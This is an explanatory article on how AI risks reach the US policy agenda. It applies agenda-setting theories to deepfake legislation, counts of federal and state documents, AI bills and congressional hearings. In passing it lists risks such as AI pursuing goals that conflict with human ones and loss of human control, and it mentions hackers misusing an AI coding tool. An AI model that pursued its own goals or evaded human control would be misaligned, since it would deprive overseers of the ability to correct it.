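# Which AI risks reach the policy agenda and who decides

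## How does an issue get onto the policy agenda?

The policy agenda is the set of issues that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. Agenda-setting is how some issues gain that attention and others do not. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in fields such as health care, transport, nuclear power and pollution. Most of the terms used to discuss why lawmakers take up one risk from artificial intelligence (AI) and pass over another come from their theories.

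Writers on AI policy commonly sort the risks into two groups. Present harms are those already documented, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) and harm to chatbot users. Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale, such as the use of AI to cause mass casualties, loss of human control over AI systems, and human extinction. People disagree about where to draw the line, and some harms fit both groups. For example, criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and an attack on a power grid or hospital network could kill large numbers of people. Any count of the attention each group receives therefore depends partly on how researchers classify such cases.

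### Public discussion and official business

Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, drew the field's basic distinction between the systemic agenda and institutional agendas. The systemic agenda is the general range of controversies that a community regards as legitimate public concerns. An institutional agenda is the set of concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for active consideration, such as a legislative calendar or a court's docket. An issue can be firmly established in public debate without being on any committee's calendar. Cobb and Elder expected institutions always to lag behind public controversy, and to lag further during depressions, wars and periods of technological change. They also hypothesized that a wider gap between the two agendas brings more frequent and more intense political conflict.

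Scholars have tended to study the public's agenda and policymakers' agenda separately, the first in a media studies tradition and the second in a policy studies tradition (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013, *A Failure to Communicate*). A poll in which many people say they worry about AI is evidence of public concern, but much weaker evidence of what Congress will take up.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out in *The Politics of Attention* that American officials get more information from agencies, academics, companies, interest groups and the press than they can weigh, so a lack of information seldom explains the gap. Officials are short of attention, and Jones and Baumgartner define agenda-setting as the process of ranking information for action and allocating attention among problems. Time a committee spends on one subject is unavailable for others, so some writers expect attention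 to one AI risk to crowd out attention to others.

Cobb and Elder also observed that old items tend to come first. Medical care returned to the congressional agenda through the 1950s and early 1960s until Congress passed a law, and Social Security comes back for periodic revision. A new item needs the support of at least some well-placed officials, whom Cobb and Elder called the "ultimate guardians of the formal agenda". They are now commonly called gatekeepers, meaning people or bodies that can decide whether an issue gets a hearing, a draft bill or a vote. A gatekeeper may agree to consider a colleague's issue in return for time on one of their own.

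Some groups have better access to gatekeepers than others. An official may owe something to a group or belong to it, and some groups have more money, more public esteem or an economic position too important to ignore. Access also varies by venue, meaning the institution that decides an issue, such as a committee, a state legislature, an agency or a court. Cobb and Elder give the example of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which got no support when it first pressed its demands on Congress and the presidency but did much better through a series of court cases.

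### Problems, policies and politics

The most widely used account of how an issue gets onto the policy agenda is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). According to a SuperSummary study guide, Kingdon drew on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transport. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, published in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that, in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently of one another and combine unpredictably. Kingdon turned this into three streams of activity.

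In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. Many bad conditions never reach that point. A condition can get there through a change in a statistic, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws officials' attention to a problem.

In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups develop proposals, often well before anyone in power asks for them. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes how these specialists refine early ideas by asking whether they are technically workable, affordable and compatible with prevailing values.

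The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest group campaigns and changes in who holds office. These make officials more or less receptive to a given problem and solution.

An issue advances when someone joins the three streams during a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, lobbyists, officials or advocates, and they are willing to spend time and reputation on attaching a proposal to a problem that officials happen to be noticing. In this theory, policymaking does not follow the textbook order in which officials identify a problem, the bureaucracy lists the options and officials pick the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a solution may have to exist before attention arrives, because attention often shifts to another problem before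 anyone can work out options from scratch. Advocates who start drafting after a crisis are therefore usually too late.

Kingdon also distinguished the governmental agenda, the subjects officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the shorter list of subjects they are about to act on. A hearing is a sign that an issue is on the governmental agenda, and a scheduled vote is a sign that it has reached the decision agenda. Many issues never get that far.

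Schiff's article is an early application of Kingdon's framework to AI. Schiff coded the problems, solutions, focusing events and indicators in 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The documents mentioned ethics strikingly often, but the events and indicators overwhelmingly concerned economic benefits and geopolitical competition, and broad ethical statements often came without specific proposals. Privacy, transparency and trust received considerable attention, sometimes on the ground that trustworthy AI would attract more customers. Fairness, inequality and human rights received somewhat less. Almost every document called for public participation, but most of the concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

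Schiff's explanation uses Kingdon's tests. Officials could picture a technical fix for privacy, but seriously addressing inequality might have conflicted with the goal of promoting innovation. Agencies may also have interpreted government-wide language about ethics according to their own habits and existing tools. Schiff rightly presents these explanations as preliminary, because strategy documents contain what officials chose to publish and little about the proposals they discarded.

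### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Sexual deepfakes are an AI harm that went from complaint to federal law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes seven offences, with prison terms of up to two years for images of adults and three years for images of minors.

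In the problem stream, deepfake pornography became identified with Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old from Aledo, Texas. In October 2023 she learned that a fellow student had used an app to make fake explicit photos of her and eight other girls. Her mother, Anna McAdams, could not get the images removed through warrants or appeals to Snapchat. They came down within an hour when Senator Ted Cruz of Texas intervened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bill Targeting Deepfake Porn Unanimously Passes Senate*. Cruz later cited the Texas case alongside others, including one in Florida where middle-school boys had made sexual images of classmates aged 12 and 13.

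Proposals were already circulating. For about twelve years, states had been passing laws against distributing intimate images without consent. In 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue, although that statute did not expressly mention generated or altered images. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform?* (2025), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit, ran a voluntary removal tool also called Take It Down. The sponsors could therefore present a new AI harm as an extension of an issue that legislators had already accepted, which is an easier route than the one Cobb and Elder predicted for wholly new issues.

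The bill met unusually little political opposition. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024 with a group of 14 senators, seven from each party, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Federal Fix Needed for Victims of Revenge and Deepfake Pornography*. The Senate passed it unanimously, but that Congress ended before the bill became law. Cruz then became chairman of the Commerce Committee and reintroduced the bill as one of his first acts. By then more than 100 organisations supported it, according to the committee's *Sens. Cruz, Klobuchar, Reps. Salazar, Dean Continue Fight*. The Senate again passed it without opposition, and Congress completed passage on April 28, 2025. Platforms had a year to set up removal procedures. When the year was up, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that duty, sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America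 reported in May 2026.

All this fits Kingdon's theory, but the fit is weak evidence for it, because anyone who looks back from a successful law will find a problem, a proposal and political support. The first attempt is more informative, because in 2024 the victims, the remedy and the Senate's support were all in place and the bill still did not become law. Under Kingdon's theory, the change of Congress and Cruz's promotion would explain the different outcome, but the first bill may simply have run out of time.

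The case also illustrates three questions that arguments about AI policy often confuse: who raises an issue, who admits it to the agenda, and who decides its outcome. Berry, her mother and child-protection groups raised this one. Cruz, Klobuchar and the committee put it on the Senate's agenda, and leaders in both chambers scheduled votes. Majorities in both chambers and the president decided the outcome, on a text the sponsors had put before them. Cruz was both a gatekeeper and a policy entrepreneur, which gave the bill an advantage most causes lack. Evidence on one of these questions does not answer the others. An advocacy group may raise a risk for years without finding a gatekeeper, and a company that never wanted a hearing may still supply the amendment that determines what the law does.

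### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's theory is about the moment when an issue reaches the agenda, while Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy on a subject can barely change for decades and then shift quickly. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), outlines a study of eight issues over the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse.

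Baumgartner and Jones argue that during a wave of enthusiasm, an industry and the officials who share its interests build institutions that favour it and can control policy for decades. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later the public thought nuclear power dangerous and somehow devious. Even strong institutions break down when public understanding shifts, government bodies change their jurisdictions, and opponents look for new ways to challenge those institutions. The federal system helps challengers because different venues can be receptive to different descriptions of the same issue at the same time.

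Punctuated-equilibrium theory holds that the same system of government produces many small policy adjustments and, occasionally, a radical departure. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes this pattern to political institutions and to decision makers' limited capacity to process information. Low attention to an AI risk this year is therefore poor evidence of how much attention it will get next year. The tone of attention matters as well as the amount, since a burst of official enthusiasm for a promising technology may produce institutions that protect its makers from later critics.

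Baumgartner and Jones describe a class of issues, such as child abuse, in which nobody can respectably defend the activity. Conflict then moves to the remedy, which can range from education to criminal punishment. Sexual deepfakes look like such an issue, since no senator voted against legislation on them. Minnesota chose a stronger remedy than Congress did, banning "nudification" technology itself, and by late July 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a technology writer with no sympathy for the apps, thought xAI had a good case and called the law badly drafted and far too broad.

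### Keeping an issue off the agenda

Every theory so far concerns issues that reach the agenda, but E. E. Schattschneider, in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), was interested in those that do not. He argued that any organisation is better suited to some conflicts than to others, so "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". He guessed that about 90 per cent of Americans could not get into the pressure-group system at all.

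Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this into a theory of power in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). The essay answered political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who looked for power in observable outcomes. According to SLCC Pressbooks, that approach is easy to apply but misses subtler forms of control. Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power is the ability to confine politics to issues that are safe for the powerful. They later called the result a nondecision. A demand for change can be suppressed before anyone voices it, kept hidden, or blocked before it reaches the body that would decide. Often no one has to act, because an official who expects a powerful industry to defeat a measure may never propose it, which leaves no vote or refusal for a researcher to find.

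*Nondecisions and Power (1975)* objected that Bachrach and Baratz did not distinguish nondecisions that someone brings about by covert control from those that follow from a general bias in the system. If no committee has held a hearing on some AI risk, companies may have lobbied against one, staff may never have heard of the problem, or the committee may have been busy with other issues. The lack of a hearing doesn't show which of these happened. A claim that somebody kept the issue off the agenda needs evidence of the act, such as a withdrawn draft, a record of a meeting or an account from someone who was there.

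### How officials and advocates describe an issue

Much of the competition over agendas is about how issues are described, or framed. In the standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. A single frame need not promote all four.

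Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other subjects read the same options described as numbers of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same.

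Omissions can matter as much as emphasis. Entman notes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, news coverage presented two remedies, either war soon or sanctions probably followed by war. Political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for options such as negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the public heard little about them and officials felt no pressure to consider them. Leaving options out of a frame can therefore have some of the same effect as a nondecision.

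The two deepfake laws show the same thing on a small scale. The federal Act treats the harm as an act of publication, so it punishes the person who posts the image and places a duty on the platform that hosts it. None of its seven offences covers making the image or selling the app that makes it. Minnesota's law treats the app as the cause. Legislators in both places were responding to much the same conduct, and their choice of cause largely determined which companies would have to answer for it.

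Entman allows that people may frame an issue unknowingly, guided by what they already believe. Framing is strategic only when someone chooses a description for its effect on an audience rather than for its accuracy, and the wording of a speech or bill is seldom enough to prove that.

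## Which AI risks do lawmakers and agencies attend to?

Researchers usually measure officials' attention by counting items in the written record, such as bills, hearings or reports. An attention count is the number of items that deal with a risk, and an attention share is that number as a fraction of all the items examined. Counts can show which risks officials rarely mention, but not why, and the results depend on which items researchers collect and how they sort them.

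### Federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) examined the attention that 684 federal documents gave to 24 AI risks and 14 sectors of the economy. The documents' last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They came from AGORA, an archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that holds enacted laws, bills, executive orders and agency documents on AI. The team included researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and several of its members had earlier helped compile the list of risks from 74 existing classifications.

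A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the documents. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it discussed the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures, and 3 if it set out explicit measures, usually in at least a paragraph. The document had to address the risk itself, so a bill that created an oversight body did not count as covering "governance failure" unless it described how oversight might fail.

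Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, which means a score of 2 or 3. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3, which means they propose something specific. For AI system security, the danger that attackers exploit weaknesses in an AI system to steal data or change its behaviour, 352 documents scored 1, 259 scored 2 and 73 scored 3. Breadth is therefore (259 + 73) / 684, or 48.5 per cent, and depth is 73 / 332, or 22.0 per cent.

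A risk can be mentioned in few documents but covered in depth. Exposure to toxic content appears in only 38 documents, but 17 of them (44.7 per cent) set out measures, the highest share for any risk. That high share rests on a small number of documents, and AI system security has more than four times as many documents that set out measures.

AI system security is the most widely covered of the 24 risks, followed by governance failure (39 per cent), unreliable performance (38 per cent) and competitive dynamics (37 per cent), a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. No other risk reaches 30 per cent. At the bottom, no document mentions the welfare of AI systems, 9 mention risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and 16 mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, none of them in detail. Concentration of power appears in 21 documents,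 one of which discusses it in detail.

Neither present harms nor catastrophic risks clearly get more attention in these documents. Among present harms, fraud and scams appear in 160 documents and discrimination in 87. Among catastrophic risks, dangerous capabilities appear in 123, cyberattacks and weapons in 112, and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones in 38. The four leading subjects do not belong wholly to either group, so the results do not fit the common picture of a contest between the two. Much federal writing on AI concerns whether systems work, whether attackers can break into them, whether government can keep up, and who is winning the AI race.

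Hung and colleagues suggest that risks that fit an established regulatory category, such as privacy or computer security, are easier to write about than harms that are indirect, cumulative or nobody's clear responsibility. One would expect the same from Cobb and Elder's observation that old agenda items come first.

Several features of the count limit what anyone can conclude from it. It gives proposed and enacted texts equal weight, so a bill that one member introduced and nobody debated counts as much as a major executive order. Many of the items are evidence that an individual member was interested in a risk, not that the risk was on what Kingdon calls the governmental agenda. Some entries are single sections of longer acts. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility examined 1,804 state and federal AI bills from 2023 to mid-April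 2025 and found that bills often borrow and refine one another's language, so ten bills on a risk may contain far fewer than ten separate ideas.

The coding is another source of doubt. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* tested five language models against six human reviewers on only six documents. That is a small test for 24 risks, some of which appear in fewer than 5% of documents, and Hung and colleagues call for more extensive validation. Their appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. This may be only a printing error, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the counts of 160 and 112 should be swapped too.

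Finally, the archive leaves out most general laws that affect AI without naming it. Rules on bank supervision, medical privacy, competition and pollution may already cover some of the harms that AI documents neglect.

### How federal attention compares with expert concern

Hung and colleagues compared their counts with a survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey, conducted in late 2025, covered the same 24 risks and had 272 AI specialists as participants. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Each expert rated the severity of risks within their own expertise from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), assuming that governments and organisations added no AI-specific precautions over the next five years. "Catastrophic"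 meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by late 2030. The table lists the five risks they rated most severe alongside the federal counts.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents mentioning it | Depth |
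|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 (18%) | 32.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 (37%) | 16.3% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 (16%) | 42.9% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 (3%) | 4.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 (13%) | 27.5% |

The clearest mismatch is over concentration of power, which experts rated almost as severe as weapons but federal documents barely cover. Federal attention to competitive dynamics appears to match expert concern, but the coverage has little depth. Geopolitical competition was already prominent in the federal strategy documents that Schiff studied, and the model may have counted some such documents as mentioning the danger of racing.

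The experts' ranking is itself uncertain. Only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the top five risks, and the margins of error on their probabilities overlap. The order also changed when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns: excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. The experts' probabilities are far higher than those from earlier forecasting tournaments, which ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Timing also complicates the comparison with the documents, because the experts answered in late 2025 and some of the documents date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

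Hung and colleagues made their own comparison by sector. The experts had also rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled a rating *v* to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

divergence = (*v* − 1) / 4 − (documents mentioning both the risk and the sector) / (documents mentioning the risk)

Experts rated finance and insurance 5 for vulnerability to fraud and scams, and 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention the sector. The rating converts to 1, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The researchers squared each sector's 24 divergences, averaged them and took the square root to get a single figure. This method gives extra weight to large gaps.

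A further version accounts for depth by replacing the sector's share with the geometric mean of that share and an adjusted depth, which can't fall below 0.1. Suppose 40 per cent of the documents on a risk mention a sector, and a tenth of those do so in detail. The adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the coverage figure falls from 0.40 to about 0.28.

Finance and health care had the widest gaps on this combined measure. Experts gave finance the maximum median rating on 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mention it. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, and about two-thirds of those mentions are detailed. Both are government activities, and Congress and the White House can direct federal agencies more easily than banks or hospitals.

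The size of any one gap means little because the formula nearly always produces a positive number. Most sectors received a vulnerability rating above 2.5, which rescales to about 0.4, and most documents deal with only a few sectors. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a ranking of sectors.

A gap shows that officials writing about AI and the experts on this panel had different priorities, which is a reason to investigate the sector or risk. It doesn't show that the sector lacks protection, since finance and health care are already heavily regulated under general rules. It also doesn't show that the officials are wrong, because the experts judged severity, and a less severe risk may deserve a bill first if it has a workable federal remedy and the worse one doesn't. A gap, like the lack of a hearing, can have different causes. Officials may have written little about concentration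 of power because companies lobbied against addressing it, or because competition law seemed sufficient.

### State committees

State governments have often responded to AI by setting up a committee to study it. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 reports they had published, mostly from 2023 to 2025. The researchers recorded every risk a report mentioned, however briefly, using the same 24 categories. They compared the results with 65 research documents the MIT team had used to build an earlier version of its list.

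| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

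Committees give misinformation, which appears in 44 per cent of their reports, about as much attention as researchers do. AI pursuing its own goals appears in nearly half of the research documents but in no state report. The sample is only 18 state reports, so 44 per cent is eight reports and 16 per cent is three. The researchers also used a lenient cutoff for statistical significance and made 24 comparisons, so a few of the smaller differences could easily be chance. The gap on AI pursuing its own goals is too large to be chance. If committees raised the subject as often as the research documents do, the probability that none of the 18 reports would mention it is below one in 100,000.

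The comparison is still uneven, because the research documents were written to classify AI risks and can each be expected to list many, while the committees had other jobs. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive, ten gave better government operations, and fifteen gave responsible governance. Most of the reports also predate the events of 2026 that raised attention to loss of control. A committee deciding whether state offices should use chatbots might leave out loss of control without having judged it implausible.

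The same motives may explain the reports' optimism. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine areas. For government services, benefits scored 30 of a possible 36 points and risks scored 21. For health, the scores were 23 and 17, and for agriculture, no report mentioned a risk. The people the committees consulted may also have contributed. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The study did not test whether committees that heard from more industry participants wrote more optimistic reports.

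State and federal documents also emphasise different risks. AI system security, the leading risk in federal documents, appears in only three of the 18 state reports, and competitive dynamics appears in one. Discrimination appears in 11 of the 18, compared with 13 per cent of federal documents, partly because a report of up to 100 pages has room for more risks than a short bill. Length can't explain why security appears less often in the state reports, but the division of responsibilities probably does. The federal government runs the armed forces and deals with foreign rivals, while states run schools and benefit offices, where an unfair algorithm is a more immediate problem.

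### What members of Congress say about artificial general intelligence

It is hard to tell from documents which individuals take a risk seriously. In January 2026 one analyst tried to assess this for every sitting member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used web search to collect each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across almost all intellectual tasks. It also scored how concerned the member was about risks to humanity's existence and how much they emphasized competition with China.

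About 20 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Seriousness about AGI did not follow party lines. The members most worried about human extinction were mostly Democrats, but the group is too small to establish a pattern. Members of both parties often raised competition with China.

Of the 20 or so lawmakers who took AGI seriously, roughly a third, including Representative Rick Crawford and Senator Pete Ricketts, talked mainly about beating China. Others spoke directly about danger. Representative Don Beyer, who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore.

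The figure of 20 is a rough estimate. The analyst checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but the scores depend on a language model's reading of short remarks. One of the members counted, Representative Brett Guthrie, had compared winning at AI with keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency, which is not really a statement about AGI. The search could also miss views that members expressed only in private or in briefings, so some of the 151 members without a findable public position may have been paying attention. Members' views also change quickly, and the count predates most of 2026.

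### Bills before Congress

By February 2026, members of the Congress that began in January 2025 had introduced 145 AI bills and only one had passed, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, updated on 3 August 2026, lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Steptoe divides its entries into four parts. On 3 August, it listed 27 on civil liberties and consumer protection, 37 on restrictions on companies that develop or deploy AI, 10 on employment and companies' internal use of AI, and more than 50 on directives to federal agencies. Most of the bills in the last part would order a study, a report, a standard, a grant or a training scheme. Sorting the 74 entries in the first three parts by main subject gives a closer view of the harms involved.

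| Main subject | Entries | Furthest progress by 3 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to chatbot users, mostly children | 13 | One passed the House |
| Employment, training and workplace use | 10 | Two passed the House |
| Trade with and investment in China and other rivals | 8 | Introduced |
| Copyright and control of one's voice or likeness | 7 | Introduced |
| Sexual images, including deepfakes | 5 | One enacted, one passed the Senate |
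| Fraud and scams | 5 | Introduced |
| Deceptive election material | 4 | Introduced |
| Catastrophic risks from the most capable AI | 4 | Introduced |
| Other | 18 | Introduced |

These figures don't show how Congress as a whole divides its attention, because Steptoe selects its entries and some bills overlap. For instance, its tracker lists both the House's children's package and a separate chatbot bill that the package incorporates. Sorting the bills also takes judgement. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, files Senator Josh Hawley's bill on reporting AI-related layoffs under "mitigating harms", while Steptoe files it under employment. The think tank puts Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act under workforce development and research, a label that leaves out the bill's provisions to let victims of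 sexual deepfakes sue and to lengthen prison terms for AI-assisted fraud.

Even allowing for these problems, many subjects attract bills but few get a vote. The bills that had passed at least one chamber dealt mostly with children, sexual images, small businesses, defence, consumer safety and terrorism. The two employment bills that passed the House would help small businesses learn to use AI, and neither would regulate employers. Eleven of the 18 state committees raised discrimination as a risk, but it was the main subject of only one of the 74 entries, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which had not advanced.

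The four bills on catastrophic risks were introduced well into 2026, after the federal document count had closed and events had raised attention to cyberattacks and loss of control. Their dates can be inferred because the House numbers bills in order of introduction, and all four have numbers above 9,400. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, both among the 20 or so members in the January scoring, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down a dangerous system. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous activity. Another bill would let companies share information on AI security risks, and jointly delay a risky model, without breaching competition law.

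The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most far-reaching of the four bills. It would require large developers to publish their safety plans and undergo independent audits, and would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also stop states from imposing new transparency obligations about such risks. By 3 August, none of the four bills had passed either chamber.

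## Who in government decides which AI risks get a hearing?

Committee and subcommittee chairs, who come from the majority party, schedule hearings in Congress, so a bill's sponsors depend on them to get one. The chairs choose the subject, invite most of the witnesses and decide which bills the committee will amend and vote on. Their staff brief members and draft much of the text of bills. Party leaders control floor time, so a bill that gets through committee still needs the support of the Speaker of the House or the Senate majority leader. The president can act without Congress by giving orders to federal agencies or making voluntary agreements with companies. State legislatures have their own chairs and leaders, who can take up a risk that Congress has left alone.

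### Committee chairs and their staff

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool in a large espionage campaign. Before the end of the month Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify on 17 December, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Garbarino framed the hearing around how Chinese state actors had used the tool, which put the focus on a foreign rival, although the incident also raised questions about Anthropic's safeguards.

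Much committee work leaves little public record. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to a House committee's staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The briefings covered what the newest models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, as well as a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week. Measures of policy attention that count documents or hearings miss such meetings, and people outside the room can't dispute what the companies tell staff.

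Members can raise a wider range of concerns at a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes one that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April 2026. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, William Timmons asked about sexual deepfakes, and Yassamin Ansari raised energy use and the military's use of AI. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Members can raise any risk at a roundtable, but it goes no further unless a chair follows it up.

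Committee chairs often know little about the subject of a hearing, which makes the choice of witnesses important. Josh Brecheen, who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, called one hearing an "exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

### Witnesses at the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal. One dealt with journalism and another with election deepfakes. The other four covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, and the views of industry insiders. No hearing had discrimination or jobs in its title.

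The subcommittee heard 21 witnesses over 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes while writing memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared.

The paper's appendix labels each witness, and the industry's share of witnesses depends on how one counts people who have two labels or used to work in the industry.

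| Witnesses counted as technology industry | Number | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with no other label | 8 | 38% |
| Also those with a second label in academia or research | 11 | 52% |
| Also those who formerly worked in the industry | 13 | 62% |

The middle row counts Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell as industry, which is a stretch for Bengio, whose listed affiliations are a university and a research institute. The last row adds Helen Toner and William Saunders, who testified at the hearing on insiders' views, though people who have left a company are often its critics. In the text, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, which does not match the appendix, and does not explain how dual affiliations were counted. About half is a fair estimate of industry's share, lower than Leach's description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology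 industry suggests. Three more witnesses represented news and broadcasting businesses. The appendix gives no witness a current civil society label.

Leach argues that industry witnesses and senators shared three assumptions. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that its tools might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. Blumenthal later named curing cancer as one of AI's productive uses without that caveat. The second assumption was that AI's development could not be stopped. Blumenthal did not expect a pause, although two witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for one of at least six months. The third was that American leadership was a way to protect American values against Chinese ones, which Leach calls "AI nationalism". In Leach's view, these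 assumptions obscured existing harms such as discrimination and energy use, and made limits on development look unrealistic.

The quotations are good evidence that some senators held these views, but weaker evidence that they got them from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia used the same image at the third. Senator Chris Coons also spoke about Chinese values at the first hearing, before a start-up's chief executive warned against copying China's regulations at the fifth. Leach gives representative examples and does not count how often each assumption came up or was disputed. The hearings also included talk of disaster despite the shared optimism. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

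Industry witnesses were still prominent two years later. On 4 June 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The witnesses included a Google vice president, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), the chief executive of a security company and a policy analyst (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

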